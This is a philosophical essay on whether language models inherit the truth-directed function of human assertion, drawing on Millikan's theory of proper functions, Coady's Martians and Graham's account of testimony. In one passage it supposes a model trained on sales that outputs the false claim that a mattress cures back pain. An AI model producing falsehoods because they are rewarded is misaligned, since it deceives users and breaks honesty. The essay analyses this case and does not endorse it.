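# Whether language models inherit truth-directed functions from human testimony and linguistic convention

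## What it means for something to have a function, and how a language model is made

Some philosophers explain language much as biologists explain organs, by asking what its parts are for. They hold that words, sentences and acts of telling have functions fixed by their history of use, and that one function of an ordinary statement is to give the hearer a true belief. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on vast amounts of human writing and produce statements of the same form. Whether those statements also have the same function depends on what it means for something to have a function.

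Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of Australia and it replies, "Sydney is the capital of Australia." The sentence is false, because the capital is Canberra, but it is less obvious whether anything has malfunctioned. The sentence itself might have, whatever produced it, if sentences of this form are for giving people true beliefs. The system that produced the sentence might have, if that system is for answering questions correctly. Or a state inside the system might have, if it was a pattern of activity whose function was to track which city is the capital.

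These can differ. A printing press that faithfully prints a mistake from the plate is working properly, but the atlas page it prints is still wrong. Conversely, a model might carry the accurate information that Canberra is Australia's capital in its internal states but output "Sydney" because the user asked for a common misconception.

### Hearts, and things that fail

A heart regularly pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Doctors use the sound, but the heart's function is to pump. The historical theory of function, which philosophers also call the etiological theory, explains this by how hearts came to exist. Animals whose hearts moved blood around survived and had offspring with similar hearts, while the thumping did nothing to bring later hearts into existence. On the standard formulation, which Papineau (2016) adopts in *Teleosemantics*, a trait has the function of producing an effect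 if the trait exists now because natural selection favoured ancestral versions for having that effect. Such an effect is usually called a proper function, meaning an effect that past instances of a thing had and that helps explain why the thing still exists or why copies of it keep appearing.

A heart's function depends on what earlier hearts did, so a heart that has stopped still has that function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a pineal gland too damaged to secrete the hormone melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still the gland's function, which is why the gland counts as defective. Saying that the gland is "supposed to" secrete melatonin states a fact about its ancestry and has no moral implication.

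The best-known rival is the systemic theory, which the philosopher Robert Cummins set out in 1975. On this theory, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some complex activity of the whole. This definition is useful for explaining how a circulatory system works. But a dead heart contributes nothing, so it is hard to see what function it is failing to perform. A main theme of Millikan's case for the historical definition in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) is that theories that leave history out deal badly with items that cannot do what they are for. Some defenders of the systemic theory answer that biology does not need a notion of malfunction, and others that abnormal functioning is just statistically unusual functioning.

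The appeal to statistics has trouble with functions that things rarely perform. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, yet fertilising eggs is their function. Papineau makes the same point with a hypothetical case in which most of the "eagle" calls that vervet monkeys make are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. A false alarm only makes the troop look up, while a missed eagle can lead to a death, so a monkey that calls at the slightest sign of an eagle may do well. The call's function is still to warn of eagles, because only the calls made when an eagle was present benefited monkeys and so help to explain why monkeys still make them. If this is right, counting how often something succeeds does not reveal its function, whether it is an alarm call or a sentence.

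Philosophers disagree about whether something can malfunction when nothing in it is broken. A healthy frog will snap its tongue at a passing speck of dirt. Papineau holds that the frog's brain state is then in error, because states of that type helped earlier frogs only by leading them to insects. As Papineau reads her, Karen Neander, a philosopher who also defended the historical theory, held that a healthy frog does not misrepresent anything merely because its surroundings are unhelpful. So "malfunction" has a wide sense, which covers any failure to do what a thing is for, and a narrow sense, which requires damage or a defect. A model that outputs the sentence about Sydney may be running exactly as its developers built it, in which case only the wide sense could apply.

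Papineau also borrows an idea from Neander that helps identify which part of a system has failed. The heart helps circulate oxygen, but if the lungs stop oxygenating the blood, the heart has not failed. Its specific function is pumping, the most immediate effect it is there to produce. Similarly, an internal state of a model could perform its specific function while a later stage of processing makes the answer wrong.

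### Where functions come from

Learning, like natural selection, is a kind of history that can give a thing a function. If an animal keeps making a movement because the movement brought food, the movement is for getting food, even if no ancestor ever made it. Copying among people works in a similar way. A knot or a recipe spreads because people who find that it works take it up and others imitate them. Millikan has a technical theory of such copying that also covers words. She adds that a new item can derive a function from the function of whatever produced it, and she counts the item as having that function even when the producer, working under bad conditions, has made it too poorly to perform it.

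Things can also get their functions from their designers' intentions. A trackpad is for moving the cursor because someone made it for that, and even the first trackpad had this function, though there were no earlier trackpads to inherit it from. Philosophers who want to explain how thoughts come to be about things cannot appeal to intentions without circularity, because an intention is already about something. This problem does not arise for an artifact whose makers already have minds.

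Functions can also lapse. The forelimbs of penguins' ancestors were for flying, but penguins' flippers are not. So on some versions of the historical theory, only recent selection determines a thing's function. How far back to look matters for anything with more than one stage in its history, including a language model.

A language model has several of these histories. People passed its words down by copying one another, a training procedure shaped the program, and a company built it for some purpose. The resulting functions may differ. For example, a company can intend a chatbot to give correct answers but train it by a procedure that favours something else.

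### Error, belief and truth

Functions also offer an account of how a state inside a system can be wrong. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and forms the belief that a cat is there. If her state has the function of registering cats, she has made an error. On the crude theory that a mental state represents whatever causes it, a state that cats usually cause and a fox has now caused represents "a cat or a small fox", and Joan has made no mistake. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, apply this idea to neural networks. Researchers can show that a pattern of activity inside a model carries information about something and that the model's output depends on the pattern, but this leaves open whether the pattern can be mistaken. Millière and Buckner argue that explaining how it could be mistaken requires an account of what the pattern has the function of being about, and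 they look for that account in a history of selection, such as learning, or perhaps in the designers' intentions.

Truth is a belief's standard of success, so the capacity to be false is not enough to make a state a belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, compare imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant with believing it. The imagining is none the worse for being false, but the belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it brings some confidence in the kitchen. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, hold that to assume, imagine or believe something is to regard it as true, but that only in belief does truth regulate the attitude and settle whether it is correct. This idea is summed up in the slogan that belief aims at the truth, which *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* traces to Bernard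 Williams. On the account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, this aim is enough to tell beliefs from desires and imaginings. Guesses are a harder case than suppositions, and Owens (2003), in *Does belief have an aim?*, thinks that guessing does aim at truth while believing is not purposive in any interesting sense. For those who keep the slogan, the historical theory offers an explanation of the aim that doesn't require anyone to have a plan. A belief would have a truth-directed function, that is, a proper function that it fulfils only when something is true. If none of a model's states has such a function, then by this standard none of them is a belief, however much information they carry.

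A state with a truth-directed function can have other functions too. Papineau discusses the suggestion that most people overestimate their own social standing, and that this is useful because it keeps them enterprising. He is willing to suppose that such beliefs have a function that they serve by being false. They would also keep the ordinary function of guiding action. Someone who enters a popularity contest for the prize money because they overestimate their popularity will not get the money.

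### How developers make a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network, a program that passes its input through many layers of simple calculations. The results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The input is text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For any stretch of text, the model calculates how probable each possible next token is. After "To be or not to", for instance, it might give "be" the highest probability.

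Developers make a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run the model over a body of text that often contains trillions of words, from websites, books, articles and computer code. At each point the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the gap. Training on "The capital of Australia is Canberra" makes "Canberra" slightly more probable after words like those, and training on a novel in which a character wrongly names Sydney makes "Sydney" slightly more probable after words like the ones in that scene. The procedure never checks either statement against the facts. Likely continuations tend to be sensible ones, as *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) grants, but the probability of a word given the words before it drives the adjustments.

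Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly, one token at a time, adding each new token to the input before calculating the next. A base model does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation, so developers adjust the same weights further in post-training. They usually begin by training the model on a curated set of prompts and good responses. Then people rank or rate the model's answers, and the developers train a second model to predict these judgments and use its scores as a reward in adjusting the first. Developers also reward answers that pass an automatic check, such as matching the known solution to a mathematical problem.

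Training on human ratings introduces a different kind of cause. Hofweber and colleagues note that people can reward an answer for being truthful, but also for being helpful, concise or elegant. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, this later training tends to weed out inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate. How closely that tracks truth depends on the raters, since one who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward the wrong answer.

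It is debatable whether training is selection in the sense that gives hearts their function. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection, with reduction of prediction error in the role that survival and reproduction have in evolution. The parallel is imperfect because training repeatedly adjusts one set of weights rather than breeding a population of models and keeping the fittest. Some philosophers would loosen the notion of selection to fit somewhat similar cases. Justin Garson, thinking of the connections between neurons, argues that selection requires only that some things persist while others do not, even if none of them reproduce.

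Even if training is selection, we cannot tell directly from the training signal what each part of the model is for. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that predicting tokens is all that models do because developers pretrain them to predict the next token. Natural selection favours traits only for their contribution to survival and reproduction, yet the heart has the specific function of pumping blood. A model's internal states could likewise have more specific functions than lowering prediction error, but it takes further argument to say what those functions are.

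This process could have produced the sentence about Sydney in several ways. The mistake may have been common in the training text. The user's question may have resembled passages in which a wrong answer usually follows. Chatbots normally pick each token partly at random, so an improbable one may have come up. Or raters may have rewarded confident answers without checking them. The source of the error differs in each case, and in some cases it is hard to find any part of the model that failed to do what training had adjusted it to do.

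### Two questions

The sentence in the example is in the indicative, the grammatical form people normally use to state that something is so. A person makes an assertion when they use such a sentence to present something as true to a hearer and others can hold them responsible for it. Philosophers call assertion testimony when they consider it as a source of belief or knowledge for those who hear or read it. The first question is whether human sentences and assertions have the function of conveying truths. The main reason to think so is that people would stop listening to statements that never gave them true beliefs.

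The second question is whether a model that reproduces such sentences acquires the function, and if so, whether the function belongs to the sentences, the model or its internal states. This is separate from whether the model's sentences mean anything. Millière and Buckner survey several philosophers who think they do, on the grounds that a model's words descend from human words that already refer to things. But "Sydney is the capital of Australia" keeps its usual meaning when a quiz-setter lists it among the wrong options, even though its function there is not to give anyone a true belief.

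A copy that resembles the original also doesn't always have the same function. A plastic heart in a classroom has its shape because real hearts have that shape, but its function is teaching. A kitchen knife modelled on an older knife does share the older knife's function, which is cutting.

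## Copying, families and the ways a thing can acquire a function

A classroom model of a heart and a kitchen knife both get their shape from earlier things, but only the knife also gets its function from them. Ruth Millikan's theory gives an exact account of this difference. She set it out in the first two chapters of *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and meant it to cover body organs, tools, customs and animal signals as well as words. She coined the term "proper function", and explains in *Biofunctions* (2002) that "proper" has the sense of the Latin *proprius*, "one's own", and does not express approval. She does not offer the definition as an analysis of how biologists, or anyone else, use the word "function", and its merit depends on how much it helps to explain.

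### What counts as a copy

Millikan calls copying "reproduction". As Roloff (2023) explains in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, B is a reproduction of A if B resembles A in some respect because A was that way, so that if A had been different in that respect, B would have differed accordingly. A photocopied page is a reproduction of the original because if the original had contained "Tuesday" instead of "Monday", so would the copy. A child's left arm is not a reproduction of a parent's left arm, because two parents who had lost their left arms in childhood would still have a child with two arms.

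One thing copies another only in certain respects. A photocopier transfers the marks on the front of a page, but usually not the thickness of the paper or anything on the back. Millikan calls the copied features "reproductively established", and a thing inherits a function only through them.

Resemblance without this causal connection does not make something a copy. Millikan imagines that a glacier has left scratches on a rock that look just like the word "green". The scratches are not an instance of the word. Conversely, a poor likeness can still be a copy. A child who pronounces "sin" like "thin" has mispronounced "sin" rather than correctly pronounced "thin".

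### Families of copies and families of products

Things that share a feature because they are copies of one another, or of the same model, form what Millikan calls a first-order reproductively established family. The photocopies of a page form one, as do a brother's and sister's copies of a gene they both got from their mother. Handshakes do too, since people learned to put out the right hand by imitating others, and would have put out the left if they had seen that instead. According to *Naming and Normativity* (Kiritani 2008), Millikan also treats the uses of a word, meaning the particular occasions on which someone said or wrote it, as a first-order family.

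Hearts don't fit this definition because they are produced by genes, not copied from other hearts. If a surgeon had reshaped a woman's heart before she had children, the children's hearts would still have the usual shape. Millikan therefore defines a higher-order family as a set of things that members of an earlier family produced, in approximately the same way, while performing or "trying" to perform the same function. ("Trying" is meant loosely, since genes make no effort.) Human hearts form such a family because genes copied from one another built them, and building hearts that pump is one of those genes' functions. The definition is deliberately loose so that it includes malformed hearts. A heart with a leaking valve came from the same kind of genes by roughly the same process, so it belongs to the family and shares its function.

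The members of a higher-order family are not copies of one another, so they have no copied features. Millikan instead uses the family's "Normal character" to mean the properties shared by all members that were produced in the way successful members historically have been.

### Direct proper functions

Belonging to a family is not enough to give a thing a function. In Millikan's definition, a member of a family whose members share some character C has an effect F as a direct proper function if it meets three conditions:

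1. Some of its ancestors, the earlier members from which it descends, had the effect F.
2. Having C helped to cause F in those ancestors, and partly for that reason, things with C had the effect F more often than things without C.
3. This correlation is part of an explanation of why the thing exists, either because it led directly to the copying of that thing or because it explains why the family spread.

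Suppose a choir puts up twenty recruiting posters, ten with a map to the hall and ten without. Eight of the posters with a map bring in a singer, compared with two of those without. The next year the choir photocopies only the version with the map. Bringing in singers is a direct proper function of the new posters, because their ancestors brought in singers, the map helped them do it, and the choir made the new copies for that reason. A new poster that ends up behind a door where nobody can see it still has this function but fails to perform it.

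The comparison in the second condition keeps some cycles from having functions. The copying requirement already excludes the water cycle, because each stage helps to bring about later stages but the later stages do not copy its features. The Earth's position and velocity, however, pass the test for reproduction. If the Earth had been in a different place and moving at a different speed this time last year, it would be in a different place and moving at a different speed now. But its position and velocity did not come to recur by doing something that rival positions and velocities did less well. In Millikan's informal summary, the features that give a thing its function won out over actual competitors.

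Kiritani applies the conditions to words using the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names. On this account, a speaker who uses the name "Gödel" refers to Gödel because of a chain of uses, in which each speaker picked up the name from an earlier one and intended to use it for the same person. Kiritani's comparison set is all the uses of words in the community since the name came into use. Uses of "Gödel" referred to Gödel more often than uses of other words did, and new speakers took the name up because earlier uses referred to him. So referring to Gödel is a direct proper function of the name. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had really proved the theorem for which Gödel is famous. Speakers whose only belief about Gödel is that he proved it would still be referring to Gödel, so the name can keep its function even when its users are badly mistaken about him.

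One doubt about the third condition is whether selection explains individual cases at all. Matthen, in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, discusses a distinction that the philosopher Elliott Sober drew, using the example of tigers. If tigers without stripes starved because their prey could see them coming, selection explains why most tigers now have stripes. It arguably does not explain why Benji, an individual tiger, has them, since he has stripes because his parents did and the deaths of other tigers had nothing to do with it. Matthen has argued against Sober on this point. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan answers a similar worry by saying that a trait which helped an ancestor survive or reproduce thereby helps explain why its descendants are here. This seems enough for her purposes, because the third condition concerns why the thing exists, and neither Benji nor his stripes would exist if his ancestors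 had starved.

Garson, in *Functions and Populations* (2024), denies that a thing must be copied to acquire a function, since he counts outlasting others in the same population as a form of selection. Roloff describes one of Garson's examples, an octopus in which the sight of a crab can activate two connections between neurons, one leading to attack and the other to retreat. When a crab fights back, the pain weakens the first connection and leaves the second in place. Garson says that the second now has the function of causing retreat, though it is not a copy of anything. Roloff objects that defenders of this view have yet to say clearly what makes a set of things a population, and that without a good answer, things will have functions merely because they happened to outlast others.

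### Normal explanations

Millikan capitalizes "Normal" to mark a special sense. A Normal explanation of how a thing performs its function describes, in general terms, how members of its family performed that function in the past cases where they succeeded. Normal conditions are those that such an explanation has to include. They need not be usual, since most sperm never encounter the conditions they need to fertilize an egg.

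Millikan argues that only history determines which conditions count when we describe a thing's dispositions. A mouse is disposed to run away from a cat, but not under water or at a thousand degrees Fahrenheit, so any description of its dispositions assumes some background conditions. We cannot define these as the conditions in which the mouse works properly, because proper working is what we are trying to define. We also cannot use the average conditions that mice are in. If someone threw every mouse except one, called Amos, into outer space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum, and Amos's main disposition under "normal conditions" would be to explode. The best possible conditions do not work either, because they would include a world without cats. Millikan concludes that the relevant conditions are the ones mice were in when their dispositions actually helped them to survive.

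Normal explanations can be more or less detailed. The briefest shows how a thing's structure and the conditions around it lead to the effect by natural laws. A fuller explanation adds how those conditions usually came about. Roloff applies this distinction to addictive drugs in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. When an action leads to a reward such as food, the brain releases dopamine, which strengthens the connections that produced the action. Nicotine and alcohol cause the release of dopamine without the reward. The dopamine still strengthens connections in the usual way, so the brief explanation holds, but the fuller one fails because no reward caused the release. Nothing in the brain is broken, so on Roloff's reading this is not a malfunction in Millikan's narrow sense.

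### Functions that come from a producer

A chameleon on a leaf may turn a shade of green that no earlier chameleon has turned. That shade has no ancestors, so the three conditions for a direct function cannot apply to it, yet it still seems to have a function.

Millikan's solution starts with the mechanism in the skin that rearranges the chameleon's pigments. In the chameleon's ancestors, this mechanism's job was to make the skin match whatever the animal was sitting on. She calls this a relational proper function, because the effect is a relation between the skin and the surface. When the chameleon sits on a green leaf, the mechanism's job is to turn the skin that shade of green. Millikan calls this an adapted proper function of the mechanism, and calls the leaf the adaptor. When the chameleon climbs onto a brown branch, the mechanism no longer has the job of turning the skin green. The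 example simplifies the biology, since Roloff notes that chameleons may also change colour to signal to one another.

The green skin has a derived proper function, which is to hide the chameleon from predators. It gets this function from the mechanism, which has always hidden chameleons by colouring them. In general, an effect is a derived function of a product if it is also a function of the producer, the producer brings it about by means of the product, and the producer made the product in something close to the Normal way. The producer's other functions do not pass to the product. A duck's feathers keep it warm and keep it afloat, but they do not do one by doing the other, so functions related in this way would not pass down the chain.

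The standard illustration is the honeybee dance. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and performs a dance whose angle corresponds to the direction of the nectar. Other bees watch and fly that way. The mechanism that produces the dance has three functions: to produce a dance that corresponds to where the nectar is, to send other bees there by means of that dance, and to bring in nectar by sending them. If the nectar is to the southeast, the mechanism has the adapted function of producing the dance that corresponds to that direction. That dance has the derived functions of sending bees southeast and bringing in nectar, even if no bee in the hive's ancestry ever danced for a southeasterly source.

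Some critics consider derived functions an ad hoc addition to the theory. Garson finds it inelegant to deny direct functions to things that are not copies and then give them derived ones. Capraru argues that direct and derived functions have different grounds, which leaves unexplained what makes them both functions. Roloff replies that adapted and derived functions are only redescriptions of the producer's function. Millikan makes the same point with an adding machine. Its job is to output 10 when someone enters 7 and 3, and 138 when someone enters 59 and 79. We could list a separate function for every pair of numbers, but the machine is always just adding. In the same way, "turn this green" is just "match the background" with the background filled in. This reply works only if the producer has a function of its own, and Roloff accepts that a device without a function gives none to its products.

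On Millikan's theory, a badly made product keeps its derived functions as long as the way it came about approximates a Normal explanation, though she doesn't define how close the approximation must be. She needs some such allowance to account for false beliefs, because her theory treats beliefs as the products of mechanisms whose function is to produce true ones. As Roloff points out, if only beliefs produced in a completely Normal way counted as beliefs, there would be no false ones. The allowance leaves some cases borderline, which Millikan traces to a partial failure of the producer.

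### Producers and consumers

In Millikan's theory, a sign has a producer and a consumer, and the consumer is the system that uses the sign to do its own job. A bee's dance, for example, would be useless if no other bee responded to it. Its consumers are the watching bees, or the mechanisms in them that turn the dance's pattern into a direction of flight. The consumer of a spoken sentence is primarily the hearer.

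On this theory, what a sign represents depends mostly on its consumer. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in their *Introduction* to a book of essays on Millikan, illustrate this with beavers, which slap the water with their tails at signs of danger and so send the colony to safety. The slap's function is to help the other beavers escape. It has done so only when there was danger, so danger is part of the Normal explanation of its success. Oxygen is also part of that explanation, since beavers need it to flee, but the slap does not represent oxygen. The times and places of slaps vary with those of danger, not with anything about oxygen. Millikan calls this kind of correspondence a mapping rule. A slap represents whatever must be the case, according to the rule, for the hearers' response to do its job in the Normal way.

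This gives beaver slaps something like truth and falsity. Critics complain that it can also give strange results. Ryder and colleagues mention Paul Pietroski's example of a creature that responds to the light of dawn with an inner state which, on Millikan's theory, means "no predators this way", though nothing in the creature can detect predators. Karen Neander preferred to say that sensory systems have the function of producing states that carry information about what caused them, an account that focuses on the producer. Millikan replies that beliefs can be true by accident. Suppose someone concludes from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Dan Dennett is in the next room, and he happens to be there. The belief carries no information about Dennett, because it did not depend on where he was, but anyone who acts on it will find him. A belief's consumers do their job equally well whether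 or not it is true by luck. Millikan therefore argues that the mechanisms that produce beliefs have the function of producing true ones, but not of producing them in any particular way.

### Five cases

The definitions can be tested on some ordinary objects and one very odd one.

A photocopied page is a reproduction of the original, but it has a direct function only if it was made because earlier copies succeeded. The choir's later posters have a direct function for this reason. A single copy of a receipt has no such history, but someone made it for a purpose, perhaps to claim expenses. Millikan argues that human purposes are themselves proper functions, which pass to the things people make in carrying them out, so the copy has a derived function. The words on it also belong to families much older than the page.

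A handshake has the direct function of greeting someone or showing goodwill, because earlier handshakes did this and people kept shaking hands for that reason. A particular handshake can also have a derived function. If a swindler offers his hand so that his victim will relax, the handshake has the function of showing goodwill and also of helping him get the victim's money.

A screwdriver usually copies the design of earlier screwdrivers, which people went on making because they turned screws, so turning screws is its direct function. Its maker normally intends it to turn screws, so this is also its derived function. A radically new tool, such as the first trackpad, has only a derived function, and has it whether or not the tool works. Someone who opens a tin of paint with a screwdriver makes it function as a lever, but levering does not become its function. Millikan draws the same distinction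 between what a thing functions as and what its function is, using the example of a rock that serves as a paperweight.

A parrot that squawks "good morning" has copied a sound, since it would squawk "good evening" if its owner had always said that instead. The earlier utterances greeted people because of how they sounded. People kept saying "good morning" because it worked as a greeting, and if they had stopped, the parrot would never have heard it. The parrot's phrase therefore seems to meet all three conditions and to have the function of greeting, even when the bird says it at night in an empty room. The third condition requires only that greeting help explain why the phrase spread, not that the parrot copied the phrase because it greets.

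This result may not hold if the members of the family are uses of the phrase, because the parrot may not have copied enough to belong. On Kripke's account of names, a speaker joins the chain only by intending to use the name as its source did, and a parrot presumably has no such intention. But Millikan's three conditions do not require an intention, and the child who mispronounces "sin" shows that a copy can lose something important and remain in the family. The question is hard to settle from the definition alone, because the definition leaves open which features of a past utterance a copy must preserve. The phrase may also have a derived function. If parrots evolved the ability to mimic because it helped them bond with companions, then the parrot's "good morning" has the function of helping it bond, whatever the phrase's function in human speech.

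Millikan herself raises an odd case, in which scattered molecules come together by accident and form an exact double of you. On her theory, your double's heart does not have the function of pumping blood, and when your double scratches an itch, the scratching has no function either. This is because nothing in the double is a copy of anything, and nothing with a function produced it. Many people find this hard to accept, because the double's heart would pump as well as yours. Millikan compares the double to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. She says a complicated structure that does useful things is excellent evidence of a function, just as red litmus paper is excellent evidence of acidity, but turning litmus paper red is not what acidity is. This defence depends on her theory, since someone who doubts that the historical definition explains very much has no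 reason to treat the double as fool's gold.

| Item | A copy of something earlier? | Direct proper function | Derived proper function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photocopied page | Yes, in its markings | Only if the effects of earlier copies led to more copying | Whatever the person who copied it wanted it for |
| Parrot's "good morning" | Yes, in its sound | Greeting, if copying the sound is enough | Whatever mimicry is for in parrots |
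| Handshake | Yes, in the gesture | Greeting or showing goodwill | The purpose of the person offering it |
| Screwdriver | Usually, in its design | Turning screws | The purpose of its maker |
| Accidental double of a person | No | None | None |

### Two routes to a function for a model's sentence

Millikan's 1989 paper reduces the theory to two ways a thing can acquire a function. It can be a copy of earlier things that performed the function, or the product of a device that has the function.

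A sentence that a language model outputs could get a function in two ways. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" might count as a copy of sentences that people have written. According to *The Language–Thought Partnership* (2014), the grammatical form of those sentences has roughly the function of producing true beliefs in hearers. Or the sentence might get its function from the model, as a bee's dance does from the bee, if the model has a function of its own.

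A single sentence can get functions in both ways, and those functions can conflict. Suppose a car dealer tells a customer that a car has not been in a crash, knowing that it has. The dealer's sentence copies a form whose function is to give people true beliefs, but the dealer produced it to give the customer a false one. If the customer believes it, the sentence performs its derived function and fails to perform its direct function.

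A sentence could also have conflicting functions without a liar. Suppose a company trains a model to write advertisements and keeps the changes that increase sales. The model outputs the false sentence "This mattress cures back pain", and the mattress sells well. The sentence has failed if being a copy gives it the function of giving readers true beliefs, but it has succeeded if what produced it gives it the function of selling mattresses. Millikan's theory does not single out either as the sentence's real function. She denies that even a biological device ever has just one function, so it may be correct to say both that the sentence failed and that it succeeded.

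A sentence can derive a function from the model only if the model is supposed to do something with the sentence beyond producing it. The chameleon's colour has a derived function because the pigment mechanism is for hiding the animal as well as for matching the leaf. If a base model's only function were to output a probable next token, it would have fulfilled that function once the token appeared, and a sentence made of such tokens would have no derived function. If the model's function is instead to inform its users, its sentences are for informing them, including sentences that nobody has written before.

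## Whether sentences and assertions have the function of conveying truths

A sentence that copies older sentences can inherit the function of producing true beliefs only if the older sentences had it. Millikan thinks they did, because talking takes a speaker and a hearer, and either could give it up. A form's stabilizing function, in her terms, is the effect that keeps speakers using the form and hearers responding to it in the same way. She argues that for indicative sentences this effect is a true belief in the hearer.

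### Why speakers keep speaking and hearers keep believing

Graham (2019), in *The Function of Assertion and Social Norms*, reports her argument and accepts it. Step by step, it runs as follows:

1. Speakers keep using a linguistic form only if hearers respond to it, often enough, in the way the speakers hope.
2. Hearers keep responding in that way only if, often enough, they benefit from doing so.
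3. Hearers respond to indicative sentences by believing them, and they benefit when those beliefs are true.
4. Speakers have kept using indicative sentences, and hearers have kept believing them.
5. So indicative sentences have often enough produced true beliefs, and this is part of why people still use them as they do.
6. An effect that helps explain why a form persists is a proper function of it. So producing true beliefs in hearers is a function of the indicative.

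Millikan treats commands and questions the same way. A command such as "Shut the gate" has the function of getting the hearer to shut it, and a question has the function of getting the asker an answer.

One objection to step 3 is that false beliefs sometimes do people good. A frightened passenger may calm down on hearing that the engine always makes that noise, even if it doesn't. Graham grants that this happens. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber holds the stricter view that testimony benefits hearers only so far as it gives them genuine and relevant information. Millikan doesn't need so strong a claim. The passenger calms down because she takes the crew's word as a guide to the state of the engine, and she would hardly do that if nothing a crew told her had ever turned out to be true.

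Step 2 assumes that hearers could stop believing what they are told, which can be true even if they cannot stop at will. Millikan thinks that believing what we are told is an inner act outside our voluntary control. Green, in *Assertion and Convention*, doubts this, since people can and should withhold belief when they have grounds for suspicion. Millikan compares learning to believe speakers with learning that the sound of waves means a coast is near. Someone who kept hearing waves far inland would presumably lose the habit of expecting a coast without deciding to.

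### Coady's Martians

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady had already argued for something similar with a thought experiment, published in 1973 and developed in a book in 1992. Suppose we can translate the language of some Martians, and we find that whatever they tell one another about things the hearer cannot see is false. Coady lists four reasons why no Martian would rely on these "reports". A Martian finds them false whenever he checks, and acting on them leads him astray. What he tells others is also unreliable, and he may be typical. And on matters he cannot check, different Martians tell him wildly different things. Coady concludes that the Martians have no practice of reporting at all, and that any community with such a practice must be mostly reliable.

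Graham thinks this argument lacks a premise. Coady's four reasons explain why hearers would stop listening, but not why speakers would stop talking. Graham adds that a central motive for making a report is to get someone to believe it. Speakers whom nobody believes have no reason to expect this, so they would stop making reports. It follows that if a community does make reports, not all of them are false.

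The conclusion that not all reports are false is much weaker than Coady wanted, since it would hold even if nine in ten were false. Graham holds that many practices of reporting are reliable, but that how reliable they are depends on the details. The weaker conclusion is still useful to Millikan, because a thing can have a function it seldom performs, as sperm seldom fertilize an egg. The argument also covers only reports that hearers can check. Coady's Martians discover the falsehoods by checking, and Graham describes the argument as concerning verifiable matters. Hearers have no comparable way to learn that they should stop believing reports about, say, the afterlife.

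To get from these arguments to a claim about functions, Graham uses a definition of his own. A thing X in a system S has doing F as a proper function if and only if:

1. X does F in S.
2. F benefits S.
3. X persists in S because F benefits S.

Graham's definition requires a history but, unlike Millikan's, it doesn't require copying or selection among rivals. A heart keeps its own cells alive by pumping blood, and for Graham this is enough to give it that function. An accidental double's heart would presumably acquire its function soon after it started beating. For assertion, the system is made up of pairs of speakers and hearers. Assertions produce true beliefs in hearers, true beliefs benefit both parties, and this benefit keeps people asserting things. The speaker benefits by influencing what the hearer believes, and has to supply truths to keep that influence.

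### How much truth is enough

The phrase "often enough" in Millikan's argument can be made more exact. Suppose a true report is worth *b* to a hearer who believes it, a false one costs *c*, and ignoring a report brings neither gain nor loss. If a fraction *r* of reports are true, then believing all of them brings an average of

*rb* − (1 − *r*)*c*

per report. This is positive when *rb* is greater than (1 − *r*)*c*, which rearranges to

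*r* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

If a hearer gains *b* = 1 from trusting a true report and loses *c* = 2 from trusting a false one, trust benefits the hearer on average only when more than two thirds of reports are true. The hearer loses an average of 0.2 per report when 60 per cent are true, and gains an average of 0.1 when 70 per cent are.

How reliable a statement must be to be worth responding to depends on the stakes. If someone tells you that a wild mushroom is safe, a true report gets you a pleasant meal and a false one might kill you. Even if the harm were only 99 times as great as the benefit, you should want 99 per cent reliability. Ignoring a true shout of "Fire!" is much worse than leaving the building for a false one, so it would be worth leaving even if only one shout in fifty were accurate. Hearers can therefore have good reason to keep responding to a kind of statement that is usually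 false, but not to one that is always false, unless they get something else out of responding.

The calculation treats the hearer as believing everything or nothing, but people are more selective. They filter what they are told, for instance by considering the speaker's record or asking for reasons. Sperber and his colleagues call this filtering "epistemic vigilance." Suppose that 50 of 100 reports are true, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 2 as before. Someone who believes all of them loses 50, while someone who believes only 50, of which 40 are true, gains 20. Filtering can therefore keep assertion going even when speakers, taken together, fall short of the threshold.

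### When lying would pay

None of this explains why speakers should tell the truth often enough. Biologists face the same question about animals. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that animals signal to influence others, which does not always require accurate information. Accurate signals are easy to explain when both sides want the same thing, as with related bees that need the same nectar. Even enemies can benefit from the same accurate information. A gazelle that leaps conspicuously when it sees a predator shows the predator that a surprise attack has failed, which saves them both a chase. But a predator that imitates its prey's mating signal gains by deceiving, and if this happens too often, the prey will do better to ignore the signal.

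Millikan thinks that human interests mostly coincide. If you have offered to collect me from the airport, I have no reason to give you the wrong arrival time. Graham takes seriously the worry, raised by Sperber and colleagues, that people's interests often overlap but rarely match exactly, though he does not claim that Millikan is wrong. He therefore looks for other things that might keep speakers honest, such as reputation. If Annie lies to Barney and he finds out, he may not believe her tomorrow, and he may tell Christine. Annie learns that she can lose her power to influence people if she lies occasionally. But reputation gives her little reason to be honest with a stranger she will never meet again.

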